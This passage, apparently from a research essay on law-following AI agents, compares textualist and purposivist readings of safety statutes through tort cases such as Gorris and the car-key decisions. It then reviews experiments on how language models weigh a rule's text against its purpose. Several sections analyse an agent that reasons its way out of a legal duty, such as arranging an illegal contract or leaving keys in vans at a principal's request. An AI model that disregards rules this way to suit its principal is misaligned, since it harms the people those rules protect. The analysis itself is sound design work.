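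Doerfler rejects the comparison between Congress and a company. The members of a company have agreed to leave its legal strategy to the general counsel, but members of Congress have never agreed to treat a sponsor's views as their own. Congress also has no mechanism for reconciling the intentions of a committee's drafters with those of the people who drafted later amendments. He concludes that Congress intends little beyond enacting the text.

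Yet Doerfler also thinks that interpreters need the idea of intent. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to stop using the armed forces in hostilities within sixty days unless, among other things, Congress "has declared war". If interpreters ignored the resolution's aim, the 1941 declaration of war on Japan would satisfy that condition for ever. Everyone takes it to require a new declaration because they can see what Congress was trying to do. Doerfler therefore recommends that interpreters adopt the useful fiction that a single author wrote the statute for the public as well as for officials. An interpreter who looked beyond the formal legal sources would then have as much reason to consult speeches and news coverage as committee reports, since far more people saw the speeches and coverage. An AI agent could, on this view, reasonably treat a newspaper story about the accident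 that led to a safety rule as evidence of the rule's purpose.

*Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) shows that textualists and purposivists both have doubts about real legislative intent. Hart and Sacks shared these doubts, so they presumed that legislators were reasonable instead of searching for what actual legislators thought. Manning treats "legislative intent" as a metaphor for the problem of attributing a decision to a body that has no mind. Solving that problem requires a view about the proper roles of legislatures and courts, which facts about the legislature cannot supply.

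Courts can apply a protective-purpose test despite this scepticism because they seldom look for the mental state of the people who made the rule. The North Carolina court inferred the purpose of the telephone-booth rule from its scope, without requiring proof that an official at the highway department had thought about pedestrians. If the test required such proof, it would fail for most local safety rules.

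But an attributed purpose depends partly on the method of attribution. If Ekins is right, the legislature adopted a plan, and an agent's finding is correct if it matches that plan. If the purpose is instead whatever a reasonable reader would attribute to the statute, two agents could follow different methods without error and still disagree about whom the statute protects. The designer would then have to specify a method before anyone could judge whether the agent's answer was correct.

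### Clear words and a missing purpose

Textualist judges normally stop once the words are clear, but a protective-purpose test also requires them to identify the statute's purpose. The order in *Gorris* plainly required pens, and the court still had to decide what the pens were for. MacCallum explains that meaning and purpose are separate questions because people can usually understand a statute's words from the conventions of the language without knowing why the legislature chose them. They have to, because the words are the main evidence of the purpose. So a reader can understand what a rule requires without knowing whom it protects.

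Textualists answer that they can infer a statute's purpose from its text and structure. Scalia and Garner accept purpose as part of the context that gives words meaning, but only under strict conditions, which Kovner sets out. The interpreter must draw the purpose from the text itself, not from outside sources or assumptions about what the drafters wanted. The interpreter must also describe the purpose as concretely as possible, without assuming an answer to the disputed question, and may not use it to contradict the text or add to it unless the drafters made an obvious mistake.

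These conditions work well in *Gorris*. A textualist could reach the same finding as Chief Baron Kelly from the Act's long title. The ban on assuming the answer also rules out a loose description of the Act's purpose, such as "protecting livestock owners from loss", which would decide the case for the owner of the drowned sheep.

Textualist methods are harder to apply when a statute doesn't say whom it protects. A textualist can often infer the class from what a rule covers, since a rule about guards on machines points to the people who work near them. But sometimes the words fit several classes equally well, and the textualist has no permitted way to choose. A court can then decline to rely on the statute and decide the claim under the ordinary law of negligence. An agent would need a default. If it assumed that a silent statute protects nobody in particular, it could ignore a safety rule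 just because the drafter was brief. Assuming that the statute protects everyone a breach might hurt seems safer, because the agent would then ignore few safety rules, and obeying an unnecessary one usually does less harm than the injury that a necessary one prevents.

Disregarding a statute because the victim is outside the protected class conflicts more deeply with the last of Scalia and Garner's conditions. A court that makes this finding leaves the statute in force, but an agent that disregarded the statute would be adding an exception that the legislature never enacted. Suppose a designer told an agent to read every statute as a textualist but to obey only those duties whose breach might harm the people the statute protects. Under the 1885 Act, the agent would conclude that Warren's contract was illegal and arrange it anyway, because hiring a clergyman threatened no manual worker's wages.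 This filter is incompatible with strict textualism because it puts a statute's purpose above its text, whichever method the agent uses to read the words.

Courts that call themselves textualist also rely on purpose more than Scalia and Garner allow. Kovner, a federal judge who once clerked for Scalia, gives three examples from the Supreme Court. One is *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which concerned people who broke into the Capitol on January 6, 2021. One part of the relevant statute punishes destroying or altering records needed for an official proceeding, and the next part punishes anyone who "otherwise" obstructs one. The Court limited the second part to interference with records and similar things. One of its reasons was that Congress had passed the statute after the collapse of the energy company Enron exposed a gap in existing law, which made it a crime to persuade others to shred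 documents but not to shred them oneself. The Court thought it would be peculiar for Congress to hide a much broader crime in a statute meant to close that gap. Kovner observes that the text does not show whether legislators facing a huge fraud wanted a narrow repair or tough new penalties.

In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the justices disagreed about which drug offenders could avoid mandatory minimum sentences. The majority preferred the reading that better separated serious offenders from less serious ones. The dissent began by describing the statute as a major reform that reduced prison numbers. Each side accused the other of relying on purpose. Kovner's third example is *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), which she argued for the government and lost. The government could deport an immigrant for a conviction relating to a federally controlled drug. Kansas controlled 306 drugs, and federal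 law controlled all but nine of them. The Court held that a conviction under the Kansas law did not automatically count. In her view, the Court was inferring that Congress would rather deport too few people than too many, though the opinion called this reasoning "context" and "history".

An agent that learned textualism from recent opinions might therefore learn something looser than the method in *Reading Law*. Textualists also differ in how they read statutes. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) lists choices that a textualist has to make, including which context to consider. An instruction to "be a textualist" would leave those choices to the model.

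### One rule under both methods

The Congressional Research Service introduces statutory interpretation with "No vehicles in the park", an imaginary law that lawyers have argued about for decades. Suppose a town enacts it as a safety rule and puts it in a chapter of its code headed "Public safety". The minutes show that the council acted after a delivery van hit a child near the playground.

A textualist starts from the statute's words and does not use the minutes. The words ban every vehicle, moving or parked, from the whole park at all hours. The heading points to injuries rather than damaged lawns or noise. Described concretely, the purpose is to stop vehicles from injuring people in the park, so the protected class is anyone there.

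A purposivist starts from the accident. Delivery vans were driving where children play, and a reasonable council would want to protect visitors on foot from traffic. The words and the heading fit that aim. The purposivist would probably count adults as protected, because no reasonable council would care only about children, but has less reason to count people who were not visiting the park on foot.

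| Person and harm | Textualist finding | Purposivist finding |
|---|---|---|
| An adult jogger, hit by a van | Protected | Protected |
| A neighbour, kept awake by engines | Not protected | Not protected |
| A passenger, hurt when the van slides into the pond | Protected, as a person in the park whom a vehicle injured | Probably not protected, as the council was worried about people on foot |
| A night-time maintenance worker, hit after closing | Protected, as the ban applies at all hours | Doubtful, as the council was worried about visitors |

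The two methods give the same answer in central cases but differ in borderline ones, where an agent would most need help. If a principal wants to send a van through the park at five in the morning and reports that the gates are locked, the textualist reading leaves the agent with more people to worry about, while the purposivist reading makes it easier to conclude that nobody the rule protects is at risk.

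Without the heading, the textualist has almost no evidence of the rule's purpose, because the words alone fit protecting lawns or quiet as well as they fit protecting safety. The purposivist can still use the minutes. If those are missing too, the purposivist can presume that the council acted reasonably, but that presumption also supports all three purposes.

The textualist finding is broader in this example because the rule's words are general and the accident was specific. The textualist reading was also broader in *Holy Trinity*, but it isn't always. A heavy drone flying low over the playground may not be a "vehicle" in ordinary speech, so a textualist could find no breach, while a purposivist would see the danger the council wanted to prevent. The results are reversed for an ambulance coming for an injured child. It is a vehicle on any reading of the word, so a textualist would need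 an exception from elsewhere in the law to let it in. A purposivist can let it in because keeping it out would defeat the rule's purpose.

### Legislatures that choose the method

Some legislatures have told interpreters which method to use. Section 15AA of Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires them to prefer the reading of a federal provision that best achieves the purpose of the Act containing it, whether or not that Act states its purpose. Section 12 of Canada's Interpretation Act deems every federal enactment remedial and calls for a "fair, large and liberal" reading that best achieves its objects.

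An agent that applied strict textualism to an Australian or Canadian federal statute would depart from the law it was supposed to follow. A workable agent would therefore have to find out which jurisdiction's law applies and use that jurisdiction's rules of interpretation, rather than one method for every country.

But such provisions direct an interpreter to serve the statute's purpose without identifying it, so someone still has to infer it from the kinds of evidence that textualists and purposivists argue about. They also concern what a provision means, while a protective-purpose test determines who can rely on it. The Canadian wording might encourage an agent to draw a protected class generously, but it would not show whether the pen rule was meant to prevent disease or drowning.

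### Which method to build into an agent

In August 2025 more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) asks: "Should an LFAI [law-following AI] be a textualist or a purposivist?" The proceedings don't answer the question, but they treat it as a design decision that someone has to make explicitly. They add that society would have to be comfortable with agents carrying out that decision automatically and at scale. A widely used model would apply its method in every task where the question came up, whereas a judge's method affects the cases before that judge, and a higher court can correct it.

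*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* likewise lists interpretive method among the choices a designer must make, along with which jurisdiction's law applies and how certain the agent's compliance must be. It recommends no single method. One option it discusses is to borrow textualist tools, such as canons of construction, which are standard presumptions about how to read legal language. These tools limit which sources a decision-maker may use and provide a framework for reasoning about them. Another option is to borrow from purposivist theory, including Barak's, and constrain decisions through general principles such as justice and fairness. The paper expresses doubt that AI systems can yet do this second kind of reasoning well, but expects that later ones might. Better reasoning would not settle the choice of method, however, since Scalia and Brewer were both capable lawyers and still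 disagreed about what a judge should do when a statute's letter and spirit conflict.

The methods borrowed from law could also apply to an AI system's own instructions. In one of the paper's case studies, a user asks a system to use public information to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts, and the system's instructions include the vague phrase "respect privacy". The system could interpret the phrase by looking at similar past cases and at what the instruction was meant to achieve. Purposive reasoning could extend the rule beyond its literal words, which may not cover information that is already public, whereas in a protective-purpose filter it narrows a rule.

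Textualism has practical advantages for an agent. The enacted text is usually easier to obtain than a legislative record, and a supervisor can check a textual argument against the statute's wording. Nelson finds that textualists use relatively rule-based techniques and are more likely to resolve doubts in favour of a rule-like reading, while their opponents prefer more holistic judgment. Rules should make an agent more predictable and leave it less room to rationalise what its principal wants. But a textualist agent can obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. *Legal Alignment* identifies this as a central risk and suggests adapting existing rules that forbid lawyers to make frivolous claims and stop judges from adopting absurd readings.

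Purposivism deals better than textualism with evasion and with emergencies such as the ambulance, but it requires more evidence and gives a principal more to argue about. The principal who wants to drive a van through the park before dawn can't plausibly deny that a van is a vehicle, but can easily suggest that the council was only thinking of children.

A designer might try to avoid choosing between the two methods by having the agent predict what a court would decide, which the Lawfare proceedings call crucial for law-following AI. The agent would then pick up whatever mixture of methods the relevant court uses, including purposive reasoning that the court describes as context. The proceedings caution that predicting a decision does not explain it, and that explanations are essential to how law works. A supervisor who learned only that a court would probably excuse the van could not tell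 which purpose the agent had relied on, or whether the principal had suggested it.

Alternatively, the agent could use purpose freely to extend a protection, but drop a duty only if the enacted text showed that the people at risk were outside the protected class. It would then obey the pen rule unless there was no risk of disease, because the Act's long title limits the rule to disease. It would keep the van out of the park at dawn, because nothing in the text excludes the night-time worker. But it would also have stopped the surgeon in Bologna, unless its designer had added an exception for emergencies.

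## Choosing among several purposes, and how far courts agree

An interpreter with the right documents and a settled method may still find that a statute has more than one purpose. The result of a protective-purpose test can then depend on which purpose the interpreter picks and how broadly they describe it. American courts have repeatedly faced this choice in cases about a traffic rule that forbids drivers to leave the key in a parked car. Their decisions give some idea of how far competent judges agree about what a statute protects.

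### Why one statute has several purposes

Legislators rarely want one thing enough to give up everything else for it. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987). Congress had set a two-year minimum prison term for anyone who committed a felony while on bail. Letting judges suspend those sentences would weaken the deterrent, but the Court held that judges could still suspend them, because "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". An interpreter who has found a statute's main purpose therefore can't assume that every reading that advances it is correct.

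A single sentence in a statute can also serve several purposes. Many American states have used similar wording for their rules about removing keys from unattended cars. Justice Madsen quoted Washington State's version in *Tae Kim v. Budget Rent A Car Systems, Inc.* (2001). Under that version, a driver who leaves a car unattended must stop the engine, lock the ignition, remove the key, set the brake and, on a slope, turn the front wheels to the kerb. Setting the brake and turning the wheels keep the car from rolling away. Removing the key makes the car harder to steal, which protects the owner's property, saves the police some work and keeps reckless drivers from taking other people's cars.

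A legislature can keep some of these parts without the others. Wyoming's *House Bill No. HB0239* (2023) amended a nearly identical section, and the current statute keeps the duties about the brake and wheels but no longer mentions the engine, ignition or key. The 2023 legislators evidently thought the key rule served a separate purpose, though their view is weak evidence of what earlier legislators wanted the rule to do.

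A claim can succeed even if the statute has several purposes. In *Sagebrush v. Carson City* (1983), Justice Mowbray of the Nevada Supreme Court quoted an older version of the *Restatement*, which lets a court use a statute whose purpose is "exclusively or in part" to protect people like the victim. So one purpose that fits the victim is enough, provided the statute actually has it. In *Sagebrush*, a city had failed to send a developer's draft map to the state water agency, as a statute required, and the developer claimed $81,698 in lost interest. The developer argued that the statute was partly meant to spare developers from late bureaucratic surprises. The court found no sign of this and held that the legislature had acted solely for the public interest in careful land use.

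A purpose can also be described at different levels of generality. Suppose a thief takes a car with the key in it, runs over a pedestrian and is then hurt when the car hits a tree. The table gives four descriptions of the key rule's purpose, from narrow to broad, and what each would mean for the pedestrian and the thief.

| Purpose of the rule | Does it cover the pedestrian? | Does it cover the thief? |
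|---|---|---|
| Stop parked cars from rolling away | No | No |
| Prevent car theft | No | No |
| Stop unattended cars from injuring the public | Yes | Doubtful |
| Keep people safe on the roads | Yes | Yes |

Each description is true of at least part of the rule. Scalia and Garner's advice to describe a purpose as concretely as possible would favour the upper rows but doesn't help to choose between them.

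### The key in the ignition

The best-known of these cases is *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A company's driver left a truck in a public alley with the key in the switch, expecting a garage attendant to put it away for the night. Within two hours a stranger drove off in it and ran over the plaintiff. A local ordinance required drivers to lock unattended vehicles. Justice Edgerton held that the ordinance was evidently meant to promote the safety of people in the streets, not to prevent theft for the benefit of owners or the police, and that the company was liable.

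Edgerton gave two arguments for this reading. First, the ordinance belonged to a series of rules about horns, lamps and other equipment that is plainly for safety. Second, the same rules required bicycles to have bells and lamps but not locks. He reasoned that an unlocked bicycle is about as easy to steal as an unlocked car, so a city trying to prevent theft would probably have required bicycle locks too. But a meddler is far more likely to hurt someone with a car, which fits a rule meant for safety. The second argument is a good one from the text, but it isn't conclusive, since a city might care more about stolen cars because they cost more.

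A New York municipal judge took the opposite view in *People v. Hammond* (1958), where a driver was charged with breaking the state's new key rule. Judge Githler accepted that the parts about brakes and wheels were safety measures. But he thought the most apparent aim of the part about keys was to reduce theft, and he called it "too remote" as a safety device because it concerned only starting the car. On that view, the state was punishing people for being careless with their own property. He held the part about keys unconstitutional and dismissed the charge.

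In 1971 an appellate court in the same state treated the same section partly as a public safety measure. Two teenagers had stolen a car and collided with a family. The court upheld jury verdicts against the car's owner, relying on a 1954 report by the legislative committee that had proposed the rule. According to the report, the rule was meant to stop parked cars from moving off and injuring people, and it would also make theft less likely. Filppu (1971), in *Torts—Liability of Vehicle Owner to Third Parties*, drew more from the report than the court had. The committee doubted that the rule would stop professional thieves but expected it to deter young joyriders, and it warned that many children would be unable to resist an unlocked car with the keys inside. Filppu reasonably took this as support for the safety reading, although the committee never said that owners should have to compensate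 a thief's victims.

Githler said the statute's purpose was "not stated", and his opinion did not discuss the committee's report. Some disagreement between courts may therefore come from incomplete research rather than different values.

In *Kim*, the Washington Supreme Court found a third purpose for the key rule, which was to prevent runaway vehicles. A thief took a minivan from the car park of a rental company's administrative office and drove home. The next day he drank alcohol, smoked marijuana, fled from the police and severely injured Kim. The court held that the rule applied only on public highways, so the company had not broken it. It added that the legislature had not enacted the rule to prevent this kind of accident. For its view of the purpose, the court relied on a judge's separate opinion in an earlier case and on decisions from Louisiana and Utah. It did not explain why a legislature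 worried about cars rolling away would require drivers who had set the brake to take the key out too.

Even the same description of a statute's purpose can support opposite results. *Owner Liability for Stolen Vehicles in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, reports that Pennsylvania's rule concerns the safe use of vehicles rather than theft, and treats this as a reason against making owners pay. Edgerton drew almost the same contrast to make an owner pay. "Safety, not theft" is too loose to settle the case, since the safe use of a vehicle might or might not include keeping it away from thieves.

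### When a legislature rules out lawsuits

In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court considered a San Francisco key ordinance. Mary Stanley had parked on a city street with the key in her car, and a thief driving it hit a motorcyclist. The ordinance had an unusual clause under which a breach had no bearing on any civil case. From this clause, Justice Traynor inferred that the city's board of supervisors had not enacted the rule to benefit people injured by stolen cars. He conceded that, without such a clause, someone could reasonably read a key statute as protecting people on the streets.

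His inference is open to doubt. A city may want to protect pedestrians by fining careless drivers without exposing those drivers to large claims for damages. The clause is good evidence of the remedy the supervisors wanted, but weak evidence of whom they wanted to protect.

New Mexico's car-key statute has a similar clause, and the state's supreme court handled it more carefully. *Herrera v. Quality Pontiac* (2003) concerned a car stolen from a dealer's lot. Justice Serna found that the statute was meant to protect the public from cars that move unintentionally, and that it also contained an implicit policy of deterring theft, which he linked to public safety as well. He refused to base a duty on the statute because of the clause and because the statute applied only on highways. But he let the victims sue under ordinary negligence law, partly because of a sociologist's evidence about stolen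 cars. One study the sociologist cited put their accident rate at about 200 times that of other cars.

As in *Gorris*, Traynor's finding settled only who could sue. Leaving the key in a parked car was still an offence in San Francisco.

### Counting the courts

A 1955 law review note, *Is an Automobile Owner Who Leaves His Keys in the Ignition Liable*, lists two jurisdictions with a key statute whose courts allowed claims against the owner (the District of Columbia and Illinois) and three whose courts rejected them (Indiana, Massachusetts and Minnesota). In 2003, Serna wrote that most jurisdictions refused to find a duty in such statutes, but that a few, including Florida, did.

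These counts show which side won, but a court could reject a claim without deciding what the statute was for. All three courts that rejected claims in the 1955 tally avoided the question of purpose by holding that, even if the owner had been negligent, the thief's acts broke the chain of causation. Filppu found that most courts that rejected claims despite a key statute did the same. He suspected that they were silently assuming the legislature had not been thinking of thieves' victims, since it would be odd to call an injury unforeseeable if the legislature had anticipated it. That is plausible, but there is no way to count how many courts made an assumption they never stated.

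Other courts settle the case by deciding where the statute applies. In Wyoming, a woman left her car running in her driveway for about three minutes while she fetched her purse. A methamphetamine user stole it and later crashed into a mother and her two small children. Voigt (2012), in *Lucero ex rel. Lucero v. Holbrook*, held that the rule against leaving keys in unattended cars covered only highways, so the court did not have to decide whom the rule protected.

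Fewer courts have made an express finding about purpose. Filppu lists Illinois, Michigan and Tennessee as treating their key statutes as public safety measures, as do the District of Columbia and New York's appellate court. He cites cases from Massachusetts and Wisconsin for the view that such laws help the police or protect owners' property. Washington read them as aimed at runaway cars, as did the Louisiana and Utah decisions it cited. That makes five jurisdictions for safety, two for theft or property, and three for runaways. The list is incomplete and some of the decisions are old, but it shows that courts disagree.

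Secondary sources can hide the split or get it wrong. The law firm's chart summarises *Herrera* as holding that an owner could be negligent under the statute, but the court expressly refused to base a duty on it. For Florida, the chart gives only a rule about vicarious liability, meaning responsibility for another person's wrong, and leaves out the 1977 Florida decision that *Serna* cited as an example of a court finding a duty in a key statute. An agent with only a few seconds to decide would want a chart like this because it covers every state.

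### Do judges invent the purpose?

Legal scholars have long suspected that judges in these cases first decide who should win and then find a purpose to fit. The 1955 Indiana Law Journal note *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se* describes Lowndes's 1932 argument that breaking a criminal statute has no natural connection with negligence, and that courts which find one are following their own preferences. The note borrows his phrase "canons of judicial good manners" for the two halves of the protective-purpose test, meaning courtesies that judges observe before making law themselves. Citing the torts scholar William Prosser, it advises courts to look to a statute's general policy and give up the search for a "mythical intent". Forell (1990), in *The Statutory Duty Action in Tort*, accepts that judges' findings about purpose are often somewhat subjective, and quotes Cass Sunstein's remark that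 characterising a purpose is "an act of creation rather than discovery".

The car-key cases give this suspicion some support. *Ross* overruled a 1916 decision with similar facts and a similar ordinance. Edgerton explained the change partly by saying that everyone now knew how often children and thieves caused harm with unlocked cars. He ended by arguing from policy that the new rule would make the streets safer, and that it was fairer to burden the party who had created the risk than the innocent victim. The 1955 note goes further, suggesting that where a breach counts as negligence in itself, a judge's willingness to apply a key statute should depend on whether the case arises in a city or in the country, where thefts are rare. A state legislature is unlikely to have had one purpose for its cities and another for its villages, so this is really advice about when owners ought to pay.

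But much of the criticism concerns a different claim, that the legislature meant to let victims sue. Forell points out that legislatures seldom address civil liability when they pass criminal or regulatory statutes, and she cites Ezra Thayer among those who recognised this. Thayer is still the classic defender of treating a breach as negligence. Yowell recounts that Thayer argued in 1914 that the legislature is better placed than a court or jury to investigate dangers, and that a sensible person would not put his own judgment above the legislature's about the danger it had acted to prevent. This argument holds even if the legislature never thought about lawsuits, but someone must still identify the danger.

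An agent deciding whether to obey a rule can also ignore lawsuits. It only has to ask whom the rule protects and from what, and there is sometimes solid evidence about that, such as the New York committee's remarks about joyriders. The criticism that a finding is invented is therefore weaker against an agent than against a court, provided the agent looks for such evidence and doesn't just pick the purpose that suits its task.

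Defenders of the courts reply that precedent limits what a judge can invent. After *Ross*, other judges in the District of Columbia had a finding to follow, and a local court quoted it in *Bullock v. Dahlstrom* (1946). In *R. W. Claxton, Inc. v. Schaff* (1948), a judge who thought *Ross* "unsound and erroneous" still accepted that an earlier ruling had apparently settled the law for the case before him. Courts can overrule precedents, as they did in *Ross* and *Herrera*, but they have to justify doing so. In *Herrera*, the court asked whether the old rule had become unworkable, whether people had relied on it, and whether the law or the facts had since changed.

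Precedent produces agreement within a jurisdiction much better than between jurisdictions. Nothing obliged the Washington court to follow *Ross*, and it did not.

Judges must also give reasons, which other people can check. A reader can test Edgerton's comparison with bicycles, or notice that Githler did not discuss the committee's report. Clarence Morris, another critic, wanted the limits of liability to rest on principle rather than "the hunch of the individual judge". Forell thinks state judges may properly make law but should do so openly, without crediting it to the legislature. Published reasons can't stop a judge from choosing a purpose on policy grounds, but they make it easier for an opponent or a higher court to notice. By default, an agent's finding does not bind the agent's next run, and perhaps nobody will read the reasons for it.

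### What studies of judges have found

Broader research on statutory interpretation suggests that the key cases are not unusual. Abbe Gluck and Richard Posner interviewed 42 federal appellate judges for *Statutory Interpretation on the Bench* (2018). None accepted the label "textualist" without qualification, and all consulted legislative history. Most mixed methods, so two of them could weigh the same evidence differently. The interviews recorded what judges said about their work, which may differ from how they decide cases.

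In *Dueling Canons* (2016), Anita Krishnakumar examined Supreme Court opinions to see how often justices on opposite sides of a case used the same interpretive tool to reach opposite results. They did this with purpose and legislative history, but also with tools that textualists prefer, such as plain meaning and the standard presumptions about language. So an agent could not avoid the problem just by ignoring a statute's purpose.

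Both studies concern courts that see an unusually large share of hard questions. People seldom pay for an appeal when the answer is obvious, and the Supreme Court chooses many of its cases because lower courts have disagreed. The rate of disagreement in published opinions must therefore be higher than the rate across all cases where someone has to work out what a statute is for. Even a critic whom Yowell quotes admitted that treating a breach as negligence usually works smoothly. But Yowell says this is because courts often avoid a bad result by finding that the defendant did not really break the statute, or by stretching the list of excuses.

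### What a tester can mark right or wrong

Many statutes leave little room for dispute about their purpose. In *Martin v. Herzog*, a 1920 New York case reprinted in H2O's *Duty*, a car hit a buggy that was travelling at night without the lights the law required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found in one sentence that such lights are meant to guide and protect other travellers, and an agent that gave another answer would be wrong.

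Some questions about a disputed statute can still be easy. In Florida, a 17-year-old girl took a car that had been left with its key in the ignition and let a 13-year-old boy drive it, and she died when he crashed. Her estate sued the owner. Pleus (2001), in *Graham v. Stephens*, agreed with the trial judge that the statute against leaving a key in the ignition was not meant to protect her. Justice Recht of the West Virginia Supreme Court likewise held that his state's statute did not protect a car thief. Courts that disagree about whether such a statute protects a pedestrian may well agree that it does not protect the thief. A tester should therefore classify questions as easy or hard by the combination of statute, victim and harm, not by statute alone.

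Other laws have no identifiable protective purpose. The Indiana note cites old laws that made it a crime to drive or do business on a Sunday. It argues that nobody could say what injury these laws were meant to prevent, or to whom, so a court in a negligence case has to disregard them. An agent should answer that the test gives no result for such a law, and a tester should mark down a model that makes up a purpose.

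An answer key for the contested questions has to specify the jurisdiction and date. In the District of Columbia after 1943, the key ordinance protected people in the streets, because a court with authority over the question had decided so. An agent applying that law can therefore be right or wrong about the ordinance's purpose. If no court in the jurisdiction has ruled and courts elsewhere disagree, there is no single correct answer, but a tester can still check whether the agent found the competing readings, reported them accurately and said that the question was open. The answer key should also record the statute's purpose separately from the result of the case. In *Herrera*, the victims could go on with their case even though the court found that the statute gave them no claim. A test that scored only the result might give an agent credit for saying that the statute gave them one.

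An unresolved split matters more when the agent has to act on it. Suppose a courier firm tells its dispatch agent to have drivers leave their keys in the vans at each stop, to save time. If the rule against leaving keys in vehicles exists to protect owners from theft, the firm can accept that risk as the vans' owner, and the agent may conclude that the rule doesn't bind it. If the rule protects people in the street, the firm can't accept the risk on their behalf. The agent could cite a real court for either view. The phrase "exclusively or in part" suggests a cautious approach, in which the agent should obey the rule if any purpose with serious support in the evidence covers someone the breach might hurt.

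## How language models weigh a rule's text against its purpose

An agent will settle conflicts between a statute's words and its purpose however its underlying model tends to, unless its designers specify a method of interpretation. Several experiments have measured this tendency, or something close to it, using short invented cases, published court opinions and simulated trials. In most of them, the rule's purpose was either given or already argued for.

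### The service dog and the parrot

The most direct evidence comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026), which reports five experiments on 13 models. In one case, a restaurant puts up a notice forbidding dogs, and the reader learns that the rule is meant to stop unruly pets from making noise. Four customers then come in.

| Customer | Breaks the rule's words? | Defeats its purpose? |
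|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who is disabled, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh, with a friend | No | No |

The reader rates from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that each customer broke the rule. Louis and Paula are the informative cases because the rule's text and purpose conflict. The other rules in the experiment banned vehicles in a park, shoes in a home and shooting wild animals.

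Cases like these had been online since at least 2023, so a model might have memorised people's answers to them. To rule this out, Nunes and colleagues wrote a second set with the same structure but new wording, and tested models whose training had ended before the new set existed. They recruited 120 people online, kept the answers of 115, and ran each of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) 240 times.

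Text and purpose both affected every model's answers. Breaking the rule's words raised people's ratings by 3.1 points in the original cases and 2.8 in the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the original cases and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. Defeating the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points in the original cases and 2.4 to 3.2 in the new ones. The models therefore relied mostly on the words in the original cases but gave the purpose nearly as much weight in the new ones.

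The researchers had designed the two sets to match and predicted no such difference. They argue that the difference is evidence against memorisation, since people and models both relied less on text in the new cases, and the models had no published answers to those cases to copy. This is a good argument, but the result is less reassuring for anyone building an agent. Specialists wrote two sets of cases they considered equivalent, and some difference they could not identify still changed how much the purpose counted. A town council drafting an ordinance is unlikely to notice such differences either.

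A second experiment used newer and cheaper models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3), which gave nearly 105,000 usable ratings. The researchers varied the models' general instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Text and purpose both still affected the ratings under every variation, but text always had the larger estimated effect (1.75 to 2.72, compared with 0.80 to 1.19 for purpose).

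### What a correlation of 0.91 shows

Nunes and colleagues also averaged the ratings for each version of each case and compared the newer models' averages with people's. The median correlation was about 0.91, and the lowest, for GPT-5 Mini, was 0.775. These correlations are much higher than those for questions about ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to such questions correlated at most moderately with people's and could change with the format of the question.

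A correlation of 0.91 doesn't necessarily mean close agreement about how to weigh text against purpose. In half of the cases, text and purpose give the same answer, so anyone who understands the rule will get those right. Suppose that violating the rule's text adds *a* to people's average answer, defeating its purpose adds *b*, and nothing else matters. A respondent who looked only at the text would then have a correlation with people of *a* / √(*a*² + *b*²).

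The researchers took their human data from an earlier experiment in which people answered yes or no, and these data allow a rough calculation. Among people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering, *a* was 0.66 and *b* was 0.24, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Among people who had to answer within four seconds, *a* was 0.48 and *b* was 0.39, which gives 0.78. A model that never considered purpose could therefore match people very well by this measure, at least when people have time to think. The evidence that the tested models did consider purpose is its separate effect on their ratings, not the correlation.

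Models also varied less than people. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of people's ratings of a case averaged 1.16, while the models' ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, even after the researchers had adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as possible. The differences for Gemini Pro and Llama were not statistically significant, but the newer models showed the same pattern. So when people disagree about whether Louis broke the rule, a model will tend to give one side's answer repeatedly, which makes an agent's consistency poor evidence that a case is easy.

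### Deadlines and thinking time

People rely more on a rule's words when they have time to think. The researchers suggest that a delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction, such as sympathy for Louis. A model that answers with a single number does the same amount of computation whatever its instructions say about time, so those instructions should not change its answer. Nunes and colleagues tested whether they do by telling models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds.

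GPT-4o and Llama ignored the instruction. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus did not, as the share of their answers that called the rule broken shows:

| Case and instruction | Gemini Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words broken, "4 seconds" | 54% | 89% |
| Only the words broken, "15 seconds" | 70% | 98% |
| Only the purpose defeated, "4 seconds" | 46% | 18% |
| Only the purpose defeated, "15 seconds" | 49% | 24% |

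The difference between the two models is larger than the effect of the instruction. Claude 3 Opus was close to strictly textualist, while Gemini Pro was close to evenly divided in three of the four rows. Two agents built on these models would often have disagreed about whether a harmless breach of the text broke the rule, even though both had been told the rule's purpose.

All four of the newer, smaller models also responded to the instruction about time. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, which may be a sign of memorisation, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to wait. These effects often disappeared when the researchers changed the general instructions or asked for yes-or-no answers instead of numbers. The models' answers also correlated less with people's, with a median correlation of 0.78 and a range from 0.56 to 0.94.

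In the last experiment, the researchers varied how much reasoning the models actually did. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some let the user set the level of effort. Five models released by July 2026 answered the same kind of case 60 times at low, medium and high effort. Three of them (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) showed no detectable change. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of violating the rule's text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, where 1 would mean that the text decided every answer. GPT-OSS, a model with downloadable weights, was less likely to find a violation at medium or high effort than at low effort, by an amount that depended on the type of case. Nunes and colleagues describe both changes as a trend towards purposivism.

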